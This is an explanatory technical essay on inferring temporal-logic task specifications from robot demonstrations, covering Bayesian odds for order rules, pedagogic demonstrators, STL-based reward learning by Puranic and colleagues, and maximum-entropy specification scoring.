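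Limiting the formula's size removes this obstacle, because only finitely many formulas remain. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) repeatedly take two formulas that fit all the verdicts so far, find an execution that satisfies only one of them, and ask a teacher whether that execution is acceptable. They tested this on 36 target formulas, with up to 5.1 million candidates. Starting from ten labelled executions, the method that compared all the candidates found every target. It needed an average of 6.2 more verdicts when any sequence of events was allowed, and 2.5 in simulated environments. The teacher was a program that never made a mistake, and the size limit was only one above the true size, so with human teachers the method would probably need more verdicts.

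A model of the demonstrator can take the place of failures. Suppose a demonstrator never fails, and chooses evenly among the executions that complete the task. The three-move corridor then gives these odds:

| Task | Executions that complete it | Chance of "left, right, right" | Odds for "A, then B" over this task after five such demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything at all ("true") | 8 | 1/8 | 32,768 to 1 |
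| Visit A | 5 | 1/5 | 3,125 to 1 |
| Visit A and B in either order | 2 | 1/2 | 32 to 1 |
| Visit A, then B | 1 | 1 | – |

Looser tasks are less likely explanations of the demonstrations because they allow options that the demonstrators never used. This argument depends on the assumption that the demonstrators chose evenly among the options the task allowed.

### An order that may be an accident

Suppose a person fetches object A before object B in all five demonstrations. If the task allowed either order and the person chose at random each time, the chance of this would be 1 in 32. If the task required A first, this would always happen. The evidence therefore favours a required order by 32 to 1.

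The odds that the rule is real also depend on how common such rules are. If only one pair of objects in ten has a required order, the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 32 to 9, or a probability of 78%. A task with many objects also produces more apparent rules by chance. Eight objects form 28 pairs, and each pair with a free order has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in the same order in all five demonstrations. If no order is required, five random demonstrations will produce 1.75 apparent rules on average, while ten will produce about 0.05.

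Habits are harder to deal with, because a person who always reaches for A first without caring about the order produces the same data as one who follows a rule. Suppose that half the people who don't care have a fixed habit, and that half of those habits put A first. Five A-first demonstrations from one person then have a probability of about 0.27 even when the order is free, so the evidence for a rule is less than 4 to 1 instead of 32 to 1. Another hundred demonstrations from the same person would not raise it above 4 to 1. Five people giving one demonstration each would restore it to 32 to 1, provided their habits are independent.

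Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, recorded 71 demonstrations of six people setting a dinner table. The rules were to keep clear of the centrepiece, to place the items that the meal called for, and to put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. The most probable formula inferred added a rule that the fork goes down before the spoon. Four of the 71 demonstrations broke this added rule.

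The rule survived because of how they scored formulas. Each extra clause in a formula doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the formula, which is the same arithmetic that gave the 32 to 1. They set the penalty so that one demonstration that violates a formula cancels four that satisfy it. The four exceptions therefore offset only 16 of the 67 demonstrations with the fork first. A learner needs some tolerance like this because people make mistakes, but it can also make the learner miss real evidence that the order doesn't matter.

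Shah and colleagues note that an unnecessary ordering constraint restricts the robot without making it do anything incorrect. This is true while the forks are within reach, but if they are still in the dishwasher, a robot that has learned to place forks first will needlessly wait to place the spoons.

### Rules that the workspace never tests

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) points out that if two tasks lead to nearly the same behaviour in a workspace, demonstrations from that workspace can't separate them without strong prior beliefs or some other source of information. Better statistics can't remove this limit. For example, if a task forbids lava but the workspace contains none, nobody can learn the rule from demonstrations there.

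In the corridor, every route from A to B passes through M, so "visit A, then B" and "visit A, then M, then B" are satisfied by the same possible executions. Roy and Huang call such formulas equivalent relative to the environment. Neither successful nor failed examples can distinguish them, because no possible execution satisfies one and violates the other. If there were a direct door between A and B, an execution could skip M and satisfy only the first formula.

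In other cases a rule could be tested in the workspace, but good demonstrators never come near breaking it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, work out when a safe demonstration reveals a forbidden region. They assume they know what the demonstrator is trying to minimise, such as distance, and how far from optimal the demonstrator might be. If a person takes seven steps to a goal five steps away, and nothing already known explains the detour, the shorter route must cross something forbidden. The learner knows only that at least one cell on that route is off limits, and needs further demonstrations to find out which. Demonstrations can't reveal a forbidden area if no route through it would be better than the ones demonstrated.

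A detour can reveal an order in the same way. On the coloured grid, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used a demonstration in which wind pushes the robot into water. The robot then visits a drying tile, although a shorter route leads straight to a charger. This detour would be surprising if charging were the whole task, but it makes sense if a wet robot must dry off first. From one or two demonstrations, their search found automata that included the drying rule. These automata still differed from the true one in what they allowed after a visit to certain tiles, because the sequences involved were indistinguishable within the 15-step planning horizon.

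### Choosing what to demonstrate

The first thing to vary is the layout. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, call a demonstration an incomplete specification, tied to one starting configuration. If demonstrations are meant to teach a prohibition, the forbidden thing should lie on the route the demonstrator would otherwise take. If they are meant to teach that objects A and B can be fetched in either order, B should sometimes be nearer. When A is always nearer, an efficient person will fetch it first every time, even with no habit of doing so. Shah and colleagues moved the hazards before each demonstration in a simulation where an agent had to visit five places in any order. With ten or more demonstrations, the formula they inferred as most probable was the true one, which imposed no order on the visits. The drawback is that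 someone has to think of a rule before arranging a layout that tests it.

Varying the order on purpose takes fewer demonstrations. One demonstration with B first contradicts a strict "A before B" rule, which no number of A-first demonstrations can do. For a table with eight items and no required order, two demonstrations show all 28 pairs in both orders if the second exactly reverses the first. Where some of the order does matter, as with the plates and the bowl, the demonstrator keeps that part and reverses the rest. Given what happened with the fork and the spoon, it is worth showing the reversed order several times so that the learner doesn't treat it as a mistake.

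Failures are most useful when they differ from a success in one respect. A robot that goes from water to a charger without drying off fails for a single reason. A failure with several possible causes is much less informative. For example, if a formula joins five conditions with "and", 31 of the 32 possible combinations of truth values make it false.

When a deliberate failure would be dangerous, it can be performed in a simulator, or people can judge hypothetical failures, as in Roy and Huang's method. In their example, a delivery robot must make a delivery after each pickup before it picks up anything else. The user rejects the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", and this single judgment eliminates a formula that requires only a delivery at some point after each pickup.

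By showing a recovery, a demonstrator can reveal a conditional rule without failing the task. Demonstrating the drying rule, for example, requires the robot to get wet. In the windy grid, each move has a 1 in 32 chance of being blown off course, so even ten moves along the edge of the water would put the robot in it only 27% of the time. Steering the robot into the water deliberately and then carrying on with the task is quicker than waiting for an accident.

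Unfinished attempts are worth recording too. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia show a robot that tries to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, but the wind carries it off course and it never completes the task. An observer can still infer the goal from the directions in which it tried to move. The recording therefore has to include the robot's commands as well as its positions. It also has to leave open whether the attempt succeeded. If someone labels it a success, a method that must accept every success will infer a task that doesn't require reaching the yellow tile.

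### Teaching and merely doing

People may do some of this without instructions when they know that someone is learning from them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a study that first appeared in 2016, modelled a teacher who chooses an execution $j$ with probability

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)$ is the probability an observer would assign to the true reward $R$ after seeing $j$, if the observer thought the person was merely doing the task. A teacher with a larger $\alpha$ concentrates more on the clearest executions.

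They then tested people, about 30 in each group. In one experiment, participants walked to one of three goals on a grid. Teachers, whose bonus depended on a partner's learning, took the route that distinguished their goal from the others in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for participants who were only doing the task. In another experiment, participants lost points on some tile colours, while other colours were safe. Teachers visited more of the safe colours and went back over earlier tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group, and still earned as many points. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' demonstrations than from the other group's.

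That algorithm learned a Markov reward, so demonstrators could walk back and forth over safe tiles without misleading it. A learner that infers an order of sub-goals could mistake the repetition for a requirement to visit a tile twice. Its demonstrators would do better to vary their route between demonstrations than to loop within one.

Not everyone teaches spontaneously. *Show or Tell?* (2020) found that most people who taught by demonstration simply played for the highest score, and that their suboptimal rounds followed no clear teaching strategy. So it is safer to tell demonstrators what to vary.

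Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, advise caution about building the teacher's intentions into the learner as well. In their example, a robot watches a person walk on the pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is also allowed. If it is, a person who is just walking chooses either surface half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a robot that assumes the person is just walking puts the probability that the grass is off limits at 2/3. A robot that assumes the person is teaching becomes certain that the grass is off limits, so when the grass is allowed, it will be misled by half of the people who are just walking.

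Milli and Dragan proved that, under mild assumptions, mistaking someone who is just doing the task for a teacher is never better than the reverse mistake. In data from the coloured-tile experiment, it was clearly worse. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed they were teaching did no better than the one that took them literally, probably because people differ in how much they teach. Similarly, with objects A and B, a learner that expects teaching would treat five A-first demonstrations as stronger evidence than 32 to 1 that the order matters, because a good teacher would have varied the order if it were free. The learner would be wrong about everyone who didn't think to vary it.

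## Setting rewards from demonstrations when the task formula is known

When someone can write down the task formula, the formula defines success. Demonstrations can still show how to achieve it, and how much clearance or speed a person gives up when two requirements conflict. Puranic and colleagues' method for this case takes a set of STL formulas and a handful of demonstrations, some of which may fail, and produces a reward for standard reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves its policy by trial and error.

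The first version, from 2021, handled small grids where every move works as intended. *Learning From Demonstrations Using Signal Temporal Logic in Stochastic and Continuous Domains* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2021) extended it to unreliable moves and continuous measurements. Puranic's doctoral thesis, *Sample-efficient and robust neurosymbolic learning from demonstrations* (2024), describes both versions in full. Both versions assume that the robot can observe the whole state, that the formulas describe the task correctly, and that at least one demonstration satisfies all of them.

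### From formulas to a reward

The user first sorts the formulas into hard and soft requirements. A hard requirement covers safety or something equally critical, and is usually an "always" formula. A soft requirement covers performance, such as finishing quickly. In Puranic's grid tasks, staying at least one cell away from obstacles is a hard requirement. Reaching the goal and reaching it fast are both soft, so a robot that never moves breaks no hard requirement.

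A formula is easy to get wrong. The thesis, for example, writes the speed requirement as $F_{[0,T]}(t \le T_{goal})$, "at some step, $t$ is at most $T_{goal}$". If $t$ is the clock, every execution satisfies this at its first step, so $t$ has to be the arrival time, which is how Puranic and colleagues define it in their 2023 paper.

The user then draws a graph with an arrow from each formula to the ones that matter less. The weight of a formula $\varphi$ is

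$$w(\varphi) = n - (\text{number of formulas from which arrows lead to } \varphi),$$

where $n$ is the number of formulas and the arrows may pass through other formulas on the way. With "avoid obstacles" above "reach the goal", and both above "be quick", the weights are 3, 2 and 1. A softmax, which raises $e$ to each weight and divides by the total, turns them into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Each demonstration gets a robustness score on every formula, rescaled to a common range, and its total is the weighted sum of those scores. Here is an example with invented scores, for a robot that should reach a charger without touching lava:

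| Demonstration | Avoid lava | Reach charger | Be quick | Weighted total | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, 8 states | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 3 |
| Quick, 5 states | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Through lava | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.16 | 1 |

A good demonstration satisfies every formula, and its rewards rise along its path. If it has $L$ states and total $r$, its $l$-th state gets $r \cdot l/L$. In the careful demonstration, the first state thus gets 0.07 and the charger gets 0.53. A bad demonstration violates a hard requirement, and its negative total goes only to the states where the violation happens. Its other states get 0 because they may be good parts of another route. A safe demonstration that stops short of the goal fits neither definition.

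The last step multiplies each demonstration's rewards by its rank (the best demonstration gets the highest number), adds them up, and rescales the result. Before rescaling, the charger has a reward of $3 \times 0.53 + 2 \times 0.29$, or about 2.17, and the lava cell has −0.16.

The penalty for lava is small here, and it can even change sign. If the third demonstration had scored −0.2 on lava, its good scores on the other two formulas would have lifted its total to 0.04, and the lava cell would have earned a reward. Puranic acknowledges that a bad demonstration can outrank a good one, and relies on two changes to the training algorithm to compensate:

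- At every step, the algorithm scores the execution so far on the hard requirements and adds that score to the reward.
- If the execution violates a hard requirement, the episode stops at once, so the robot can't collect anything further along the route.

Stopping an episode early is sound once an "always" formula is violated, because its score is the lowest value so far and can only fall. The score of an "eventually" formula is the highest value so far and can only rise, so a negative score halfway through an episode only means that the robot hasn't arrived yet. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) deals with this by computing an interval that must contain the final score. If scores run from −1 to 1 and the robot's best score so far on "eventually at the charger" is −0.4, the interval is −0.4 to 1. For an "always" formula whose lowest score so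 far is 0.3, the interval is −1 to 0.3.

Rewards that rise along a successful demonstration give the robot a direction when the formula doesn't. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* gives the example of two unfinished executions, one moving towards a switch and the other away from it. Both score −1 on "eventually at the switch" when the predicate's function returns only 1 or −1, but the rising rewards distinguish them.

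#### Unreliable moves and continuous states

If moves sometimes fail, the robot will drift off the demonstrated path, so Puranic and colleagues make that path more attractive. They divide a demonstration's total by the probability that all its moves would succeed. With a 20% failure rate, this multiplies the total of a 5-state demonstration by 2.4 and that of a 10-state demonstration by 7.5. As a side effect, if both demonstrations are good and started with the same total, the longer one gets about three times the reward. Neighbouring states that the robot might slip into also get a share of the reward, but less than the demonstrated state.

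In continuous spaces, the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. The method therefore generates random points around each demonstrated state and gives each point a reward based on its distance from that state. It then fits a neural network or similar model to all the points to predict rewards everywhere else. In a simulated driving task, Puranic used eight human demonstrations, including one in which the car drove through a pothole and another in which it left the road. The fitted rewards reflected the locations of the goal, the pothole and the edges of the road.

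#### An incentive to linger

If the robot collects a reward on every visit to a cell, it can have an incentive to linger instead of finishing the task. In the lava example, the last cell before the charger on the careful route gives a reward of about 1.39 per visit, while the charger gives 2.17 once and may end the episode. The robot would then collect more reward by stepping back and forth beside the charger than by charging. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the method rescales the rewards, since subtracting a large enough constant removes the incentive. Puranic's trained robots did reach their goals on the grids.

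Puranic and colleagues also rescale rewards in their later experiments, and prove that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged when executions never end. If episodes can end, adding a constant can change the best policy. Suppose the only reward in the corridor is 1 for completing the task, which ends the episode. If we add 1 to the reward of every move, with $\gamma = 0.9$, finishing in three moves returns 3.52, while never finishing returns 10.

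### Where the order goes

Puranic and colleagues assign a number to each state, which is a Markov reward, although they call their rewards non-Markovian because formulas about whole executions determine them. Only the added score for hard requirements depends on history, and that score concerns safety.

Since a Markov reward can't in general capture an order like the corridor's, the method handles order outside the reward. For a task with several goals, Puranic trains one policy for each leg, such as start to A and then A to B, and runs them in sequence. The current leg serves the same purpose as an automaton's node. If the formula leaves the order open, the algorithm tries every order (2 for two goals, 120 for five) and keeps the one that does best on the soft requirements.

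On a 7 × 7 grid with two goals, this method found a safe route through both from two inefficient demonstrations. Puranic also ran maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a version of the maximum-entropy method for environments with random outcomes, but it failed to recover a suitable reward even from 300 demonstrations. It learns a single Markov reward, so more demonstrations would not have made that reward depend on which goal had already been visited.

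### Learning the weights from the demonstrations

Drawing the graph by hand becomes impractical when there are many formulas. In *Learning Performance Graphs From Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022) infer the graph from the demonstrations instead.

For each demonstration, the algorithm sorts the formulas by score and draws an arrow from every higher-scoring formula to every lower-scoring one. Each arrow's value is the difference between the two scores, and the algorithm omits arrows whose value is below a small threshold. It then averages the values over all demonstrations. If two formulas have arrows in both directions, it subtracts the smaller value from the larger and keeps the larger arrow, with the new value, only if that value exceeds the threshold. It computes the weights from this graph by the same rule as before.

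Suppose a demonstration scores 3, 0 and 1 on three formulas. An arrow of size 3 leads from the first formula to the second, one of size 2 from the first to the third, and one of size 1 from the third to the second. The weights are 3, 1 and 2, which the softmax converts to 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the formula that the demonstrator satisfied best counts most.

This approach assumes, as Puranic and colleagues acknowledge, that how well people perform on each requirement reflects what they intend. That seems doubtful when some requirements are harder than others. A person who reaches across a crowded table will have a poor clearance score even if they care about not knocking things over, and a robot's speed limit may be easy to respect without mattering much. In both cases, the learned weights would reflect how hard the requirement is to meet.

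They tested the graphs in two ways. In a simulation, an industrial mobile robot had to reach a goal past three obstacles. They used 30 demonstrations from an agent trained on a reward written by experts, recorded at different stages of its training. Half of the demonstrations ended in a collision or ran out of time. With one training algorithm, the robot succeeded in 79% of 100 trials with the learned reward and 81% with the experts' reward. With another algorithm, the success rates were 90% and 93%.

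The other test compared the graphs with people's opinions. One author drove a simulated car in 15 short recordings, and 146 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated how well the driver kept to the lane, respected the speed limit and kept a safe distance. For each participant and video, the researchers compared the order of the three requirements implied by the ratings with the order from the graph. The two orders differed at 47.5% of positions on average, compared with 66.0% for a random order and 72.4% for a standard combination of clustering and classification. The graphs therefore carry some information about how people judge driving, but the remaining disagreement is large.

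When a requirement is hard to write as a formula, such as fluent movement in surgery, people's ratings can replace the robustness scores. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

### Letting the robot improve on its demonstrators

In the methods described so far, the reward stays fixed once the demonstrations have been collected. If every demonstrator is slow, the reward is based only on slow demonstrations. In 2023, Puranic and colleagues added a loop in which the robot's own best executions gradually replace the demonstrations.

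The loop needs a way to compare executions. Total robustness, which they call VS, is the obvious choice, but it can hide a requirement that the robot only just meets. They therefore subtract a penalty based on ES, the sum of the gaps between every pair of scores:

$$\text{VS} - \lambda\,\text{ES} = \sum_i \rho_i - \lambda \sum_{i<j} |\rho_i - \rho_j|.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the robustness of the execution on formula $i$, and $\lambda$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Their own example compares two executions on three formulas:

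| Scores | VS | Gaps | ES | VS − 0.5 ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 0, 1] | 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 |
| [2, 1, 1] | 4 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 3 |

The totals are equal, but the second execution is more balanced and so gets the higher score. Minimising ES alone would not work, because [1, 1, 1] and [−1, −1, −1] both have an ES of 0, but the first satisfies every formula and the second satisfies none. With a large $\lambda$, the combined score can still rank an execution that violates a formula above one that satisfies every formula.

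With two formulas, $\lambda$ sets how much more the lower score counts than the higher one. If $a$ is the higher score and $b$ the lower, the expression becomes $(1-\lambda)a + (1+\lambda)b$. In the reaching and cube-placing experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.9, which gives $0.1a + 1.9b$, so an improvement in the lower score counted 19 times as much as the same improvement in the higher one. For opening a door, $\lambda$ was 0.3, so the ratio was less than 2.

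The loop works as follows:

1. Put the demonstrations in a store.
2. Learn the graph and a reward from the executions in the store.
3. Train a policy on that reward, with VS − λ ES as a bonus on each episode or as a term in the training objective.
4. Run the policy several times and score the new executions.
5. If they score better than the store on average, update the store and return to step 2. Stop when the store no longer improves or after a set number of rounds.

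Puranic and colleagues describe two ways to update the store. One replaces its contents with the new executions. The other, which they call strategic merge, pools the old contents with the new executions and keeps only those that beat the old average.

#### What the proof establishes

Their proof of improvement concerns the merge. Suppose the store holds $f$ executions with average score $m$, and the $c$ new ones average $m + k$, with $k > 0$. The pooled average is $m + ck/(f+c)$. Discarding $d$ executions that score $m$ or less can only raise it further, so the new average is at least

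$$m + \frac{ck}{f + c - d}.$$

In one example, the stored executions score 1 and 3, and the new ones score 2 and 4. The old average is 2 and the pooled average is 2.5. Dropping the executions that score 2 or less leaves 3 and 4, which average 3.5, above the guaranteed minimum of 3.

Puranic and colleagues conclude that the algorithm improves the policy and the reward in each cycle, provided the robot keeps exploring. The algebra shows only that the average score in the store rises whenever a better batch arrives. The hard part is getting training on the learned reward to produce a better batch, and for that the argument relies on the exploration assumption. In a noisy environment, a lucky batch can also raise the average without any improvement in the policy. Puranic and colleagues acknowledge that the store may never reach the highest possible score, because requirements can conflict or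 the environment can make that score impossible.

The proof also assumes that the formulas represent the task accurately. If they don't, Puranic writes, the agent will "learn to satisfy what the STL formula represents". The thesis describes the 2021 method of computing rewards as more of a heuristic than an analytical solution.

#### What happens to the demonstrators' priorities

The two halves of the 2023 method conflict. Learning a graph from the earlier executions [3, 0, 1] and [2, 1, 1] gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The weighted totals that rank the executions are 2.24 for the first and 1.67 for the second. The reward therefore favours the lopsided execution, while VS − λ ES favours the balanced one.

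Over many rounds, the weights even out. An ideal policy in this scheme gets the maximum score on every formula, so no gaps remain, the graph has no arrows and all the weights are equal. Puranic and colleagues saw this on a grid where the robot has to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The three weights started out unequal, reflecting the flaws in the demonstrations, and all converged to 1/3. With full replacement, the first update removes the demonstrations from the store.

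This is an advantage when the robot only needs to do the task well. But the formulas, their rescaling and $\lambda$ determine how much speed the robot gives up for a wider clearance, so the method doesn't suit anyone who wants to learn that trade-off from the demonstrations.

### What the robots learned

Puranic and colleagues tested the loop on four simulated tasks, with five demonstrations for each. The targets moved between episodes, so no two demonstrations were the same.

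| Task | Successful demonstrations | Practice steps | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | not stated | 200,000 | over 99% |
| Moving a surgical arm to a needle | not stated | 250,000 | over 99% |
| Placing a cube | 4 of 5 | 10 million | 96 of 100 |
| Opening a door | 3 of 5 | 5 million | 100 of 100 |

The door task is the clearest case of a robot outperforming its demonstrators. Two of the five demonstrations failed, yet the final policy opened the door in every test, including those from the starting positions that earlier work had used for comparison. Training took 25 rounds and 6.5 hours on one desktop computer. For this task the researchers used the strategic merge and a store of 20 executions, instead of replacing a store of five.

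None of the formulas in these tasks specifies an order. The cube formula requires the cube to end up within 0.05 of the target in at most 50 steps. The door formula requires the gripper to be near the handle at some point and the hinge to turn past 0.3 radians at some point. The robot still has to reach, grasp and carry in that order, but only because of physics. The recorded state includes the positions of the cube and the hinge, so a Markov reward can be enough, as it is for a warehouse robot whose state includes whether it is holding the box. The experiments are good evidence that the method can teach a chain of skills, but they don't test a rule like "dry off before recharging", where the final state looks the same whether or not the robot followed the rule.

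#### The dragged cube

With the cube-placing policy, the robot picked up the cube and carried it to targets in the air, but pushed or dragged it across the surface to targets on the table. Puranic and colleagues considered this remarkable because the robot had discovered an acceptable way to do the task that the demonstrations may not have contained.

Dragging satisfies both formulas, so it is correct for the stated task. Whether it is acceptable depends on things the formulas leave out. Dragging is fine for a plastic cube on a bare table, but less so for a full cup or a lens that could scratch. If the demonstrators had a reason for always lifting the object, training on the five recordings did not preserve it. Someone who wants the cube lifted has to add a formula, such as "whenever the cube is moving, it is off the table".

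#### Two more tasks

A later version of the paper by Puranic and colleagues drops the reaching tasks and adds two with a safety requirement. A mobile robot had to drive to a goal while avoiding hazards, and reached it in 98% of the tests. A robot with an arm on wheels had to close a drawer while keeping out of an unsafe zone, and succeeded in every test. Both robots still incurred penalties for unsafe positions, averaging 28% and 19%. Puranic and colleagues judged these results similar to those from expert-designed rewards.

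### Whether the method needs fewer demonstrations

Nikolaidis told the robotics site Robohub that the approach needs an order of magnitude fewer demonstrations than a state-of-the-art algorithm. The 2023 paper compares its own five with the numbers that other methods used:

| Task | Puranic and colleagues | Inverse reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to a target | 5 | 50 | 50 |
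| Moving a surgical arm to a needle | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Placing a cube | 5 | 16 | 20 |
| Opening a door | 5 | 16 | 100 |

The demonstration counts for the other methods come from other papers, and using 50 demonstrations doesn't necessarily show that 10 would fail. In the study cited for the first task, every method had 50 demonstrations and eventually succeeded. The evidence is better for the needle task, where an earlier study found that success dropped drastically with only 10 demonstrations.

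The two figures of 16 are weaker still. In the text of their paper, Puranic and colleagues report that the method in question, OPIRL, used between 4 and 16 demonstrations on both tasks. On the door task, learning was less stable with 4 than with 16, but they count OPIRL among the methods that completed the task. If 4 demonstrations can be enough, using 5 is no improvement. In the later version, they add that the comparisons took place "under identical training conditions", but the counts are unchanged.

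The number of demonstrations needed, even for a single algorithm, depends heavily on who measures it and how. On the frozen lake, the 2023 paper reports that maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning needs at least 50 demonstrations on the 4 × 4 map and 300 on the 8 × 8 map. Puranic's thesis gives 150 and 800. Both sets of numbers are far above the four or five that the formula-based method used, so it clearly used fewer demonstrations on these grids, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

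#### Where the demonstrations came from

For the four robot tasks in the 2023 paper, Puranic and colleagues recorded demonstrations from an agent they had trained on a detailed reward written by experts. This is a reasonable way to get demonstrations for a benchmark, but it requires someone to write a reward first, which apprenticeship learning is supposed to avoid. Five recordings of an agent may also be more consistent than demonstrations from five people. The researchers did make the five frozen-lake demonstrations by hand, and the earlier work also used human demonstrations, but these were for easier tasks, such as clicking through a grid or steering a simulated car.

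#### What the formulas contribute

The method also gets information that most of the baselines lack. In the door task, one of its formulas requires the hinge to turn past 0.3 radians, which is also the test's definition of success, so the robot can check during practice whether it is passing the test. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method has to infer from the demonstrations alone that the hinge matters.

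Some evidence suggests that formulas are only part of the explanation. Puranic and colleagues report that a 2018 method, which also combines apprenticeship learning with temporal logic, used over 1,000 demonstrations on the 8 × 8 frozen lake. A closer comparison would be with the method in *Learning from Demonstrations under Stochastic Temporal Logic Constraints*, by Kyriakis, Deshmukh and Bogdan, which builds temporal-logic requirements directly into maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Deshmukh also worked on Puranic and colleagues' method, but the 2023 paper doesn't compare the two.

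The most useful missing experiment is a simpler one, in which the cube-placing robot trains without demonstrations. It might still learn to place the cube, because it had 10 million practice steps and formulas for checking whether it had succeeded. It also used hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating wherever the cube ended up as the target. Puranic and colleagues report no run without demonstrations, so we can't tell how much the five demonstrations contributed. Their results do show that a few demonstrations are enough when someone can supply correct formulas and a simulator for millions of practice steps.

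## Inferring a task formula from a few demonstrations

When nobody can write down the task formula, the learner has to infer it from the demonstrations. Fitting the demonstrations is not enough, because the formula "true" fits all of them. The learner can also estimate how often a robot moving at random would satisfy the same formula. Such a robot always satisfies "true", but it rarely reaches a charger without touching lava. If the demonstrators did so reliably, they were probably trying to.

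### Counting violations

*Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) presents an early method based on this comparison. The method gives each execution a violation cost, which is the smallest number of time steps one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less. For "always stay dry", an execution with one wet step has a violation cost of at most 1 and an execution with ten has a violation cost of up to 10, whereas a pass-or-fail test would fail both. A genetic algorithm repeatedly mutates and recombines 100 formulas to find short ones that the demonstrations violate much less than random behaviour does.

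They tested it on two small problems, running the search 20 times on each. In one, the action "try" leads to a good state only 1% of the time, and the demonstrator keeps trying to satisfy "always good". When the learner used only the states, which were nearly all bad, most searches returned the formula "always false". When it also used the actions, all 20 searches returned "always good".

In the other problem, a robot with a limited battery had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. Every search found "the room is always clean" instead of the formula that had produced the demonstrations. The formula it found is shorter and, as Kasenberg and Scheutz point out, leads to identical behaviour. With the actions included, a search took about nine hours on average, although the problem had only 77 states.

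### The maximum-entropy score

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues replaced the violation cost with a probability derived from a model of the demonstrator. Suppose a share $p$ of the $n$ demonstrations satisfies a candidate formula. Let $q$ be the probability that a robot choosing its actions at random would satisfy it.

The model assumes that the demonstrator satisfies the formula with probability $p$ and is otherwise as random as possible. Successful executions have a total probability of $q$ under random behaviour and need a total of $p$, so the model multiplies the probability of each one by $p/q$. It multiplies the probability of each failure by $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for the same reason. If $r(\xi)$ is the probability of execution $\xi$ under random behaviour, this gives

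$$\Pr(\xi) = r(\xi) \times \begin{cases} p/q & \text{if } \xi \text{ satisfies the formula,} \\ (1-p)/(1-q) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

To get the probability of all the demonstrations, we multiply these values together. The factors $r(\xi)$ are the same for every candidate formula, so they cancel when we compare candidates. Taking the logarithm of what remains gives the score:

$$n\,D(p \,\|\, q) = n\left[p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right].$$

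$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when $p = q$ and grows as they move apart. It has the same value for a formula and its negation, so if no demonstrator touches lava, "touch lava" would score as highly as "never touch lava". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore rule out any formula that demonstrators satisfy less often than a random robot does. They give the remaining formulas equal prior probability, so a formula's posterior probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score.

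If every demonstration satisfies the formula, the score is $n \ln(1/q)$. In the three-move corridor, a random robot completes "visit A, then B" with probability 1/8 and "visit A" with probability 5/8, so five successful demonstrations give scores of 10.40 and 2.35 respectively. The difference, 8.05, is the natural logarithm of the 3,125 to 1 advantage calculated earlier for a demonstrator who never fails.

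#### Mistakes and over-strict formulas

The score also works when some demonstrations violate the formula. The following illustration uses five demonstrations:

| Demonstrations that satisfy the formula | Random runs that satisfy it | Score | Probability relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 5% | 14.98 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 1% | 23.03 | 3,125 |
| 4 of 5 | 1% | 15.93 | 2.6 |
| 3 of 5 | 1% | 10.47 | 0.01 |

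Suppose the 1% formula is the real task and one demonstrator makes a mistake. The 1% formula still scores higher than the looser formula, 15.93 to 14.98, so a single mistake doesn't lead to the wrong choice between them.

Now suppose the 5% formula is the real task, and the 1% formula adds something that four of the five demonstrators do out of habit, such as approaching the charger from the north. The scores do not change, so the learner treats the habit as a rule. If all five share the habit, the formula with the unnecessary rule is 3,125 times as probable as the correct one.

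More demonstrations don't help if the proportions stay the same. With 100 demonstrations, 80 of which follow the habit, the scores are 20 times as large and the unnecessary rule leads by about 180 million to 1. The model predicts that people who only care about the 5% formula will follow the habit a fifth of the time, because a fifth of the random successes do. When people follow it 80% of the time, the model can only fit this by making the habit part of the task.

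The score includes no penalty for complicated formulas. On a grid with four directions, there are about a billion sequences of 15 moves. If moves always work as intended, a formula that lists the five demonstrated executions and forbids everything else would score about 96, far above anything in the table. The only way to avoid selecting such a formula is to leave it out of the candidates.

#### The drying rule

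To test the score, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues gave a robot the formula for reaching a charger and avoiding lava, and five demonstrations from which to learn the drying rule. They generated 930 candidate formulas from a small grammar of tile colours, logical connectives and operators that refer to the past. Some were odd, such as "the robot should be wet before entering lava".

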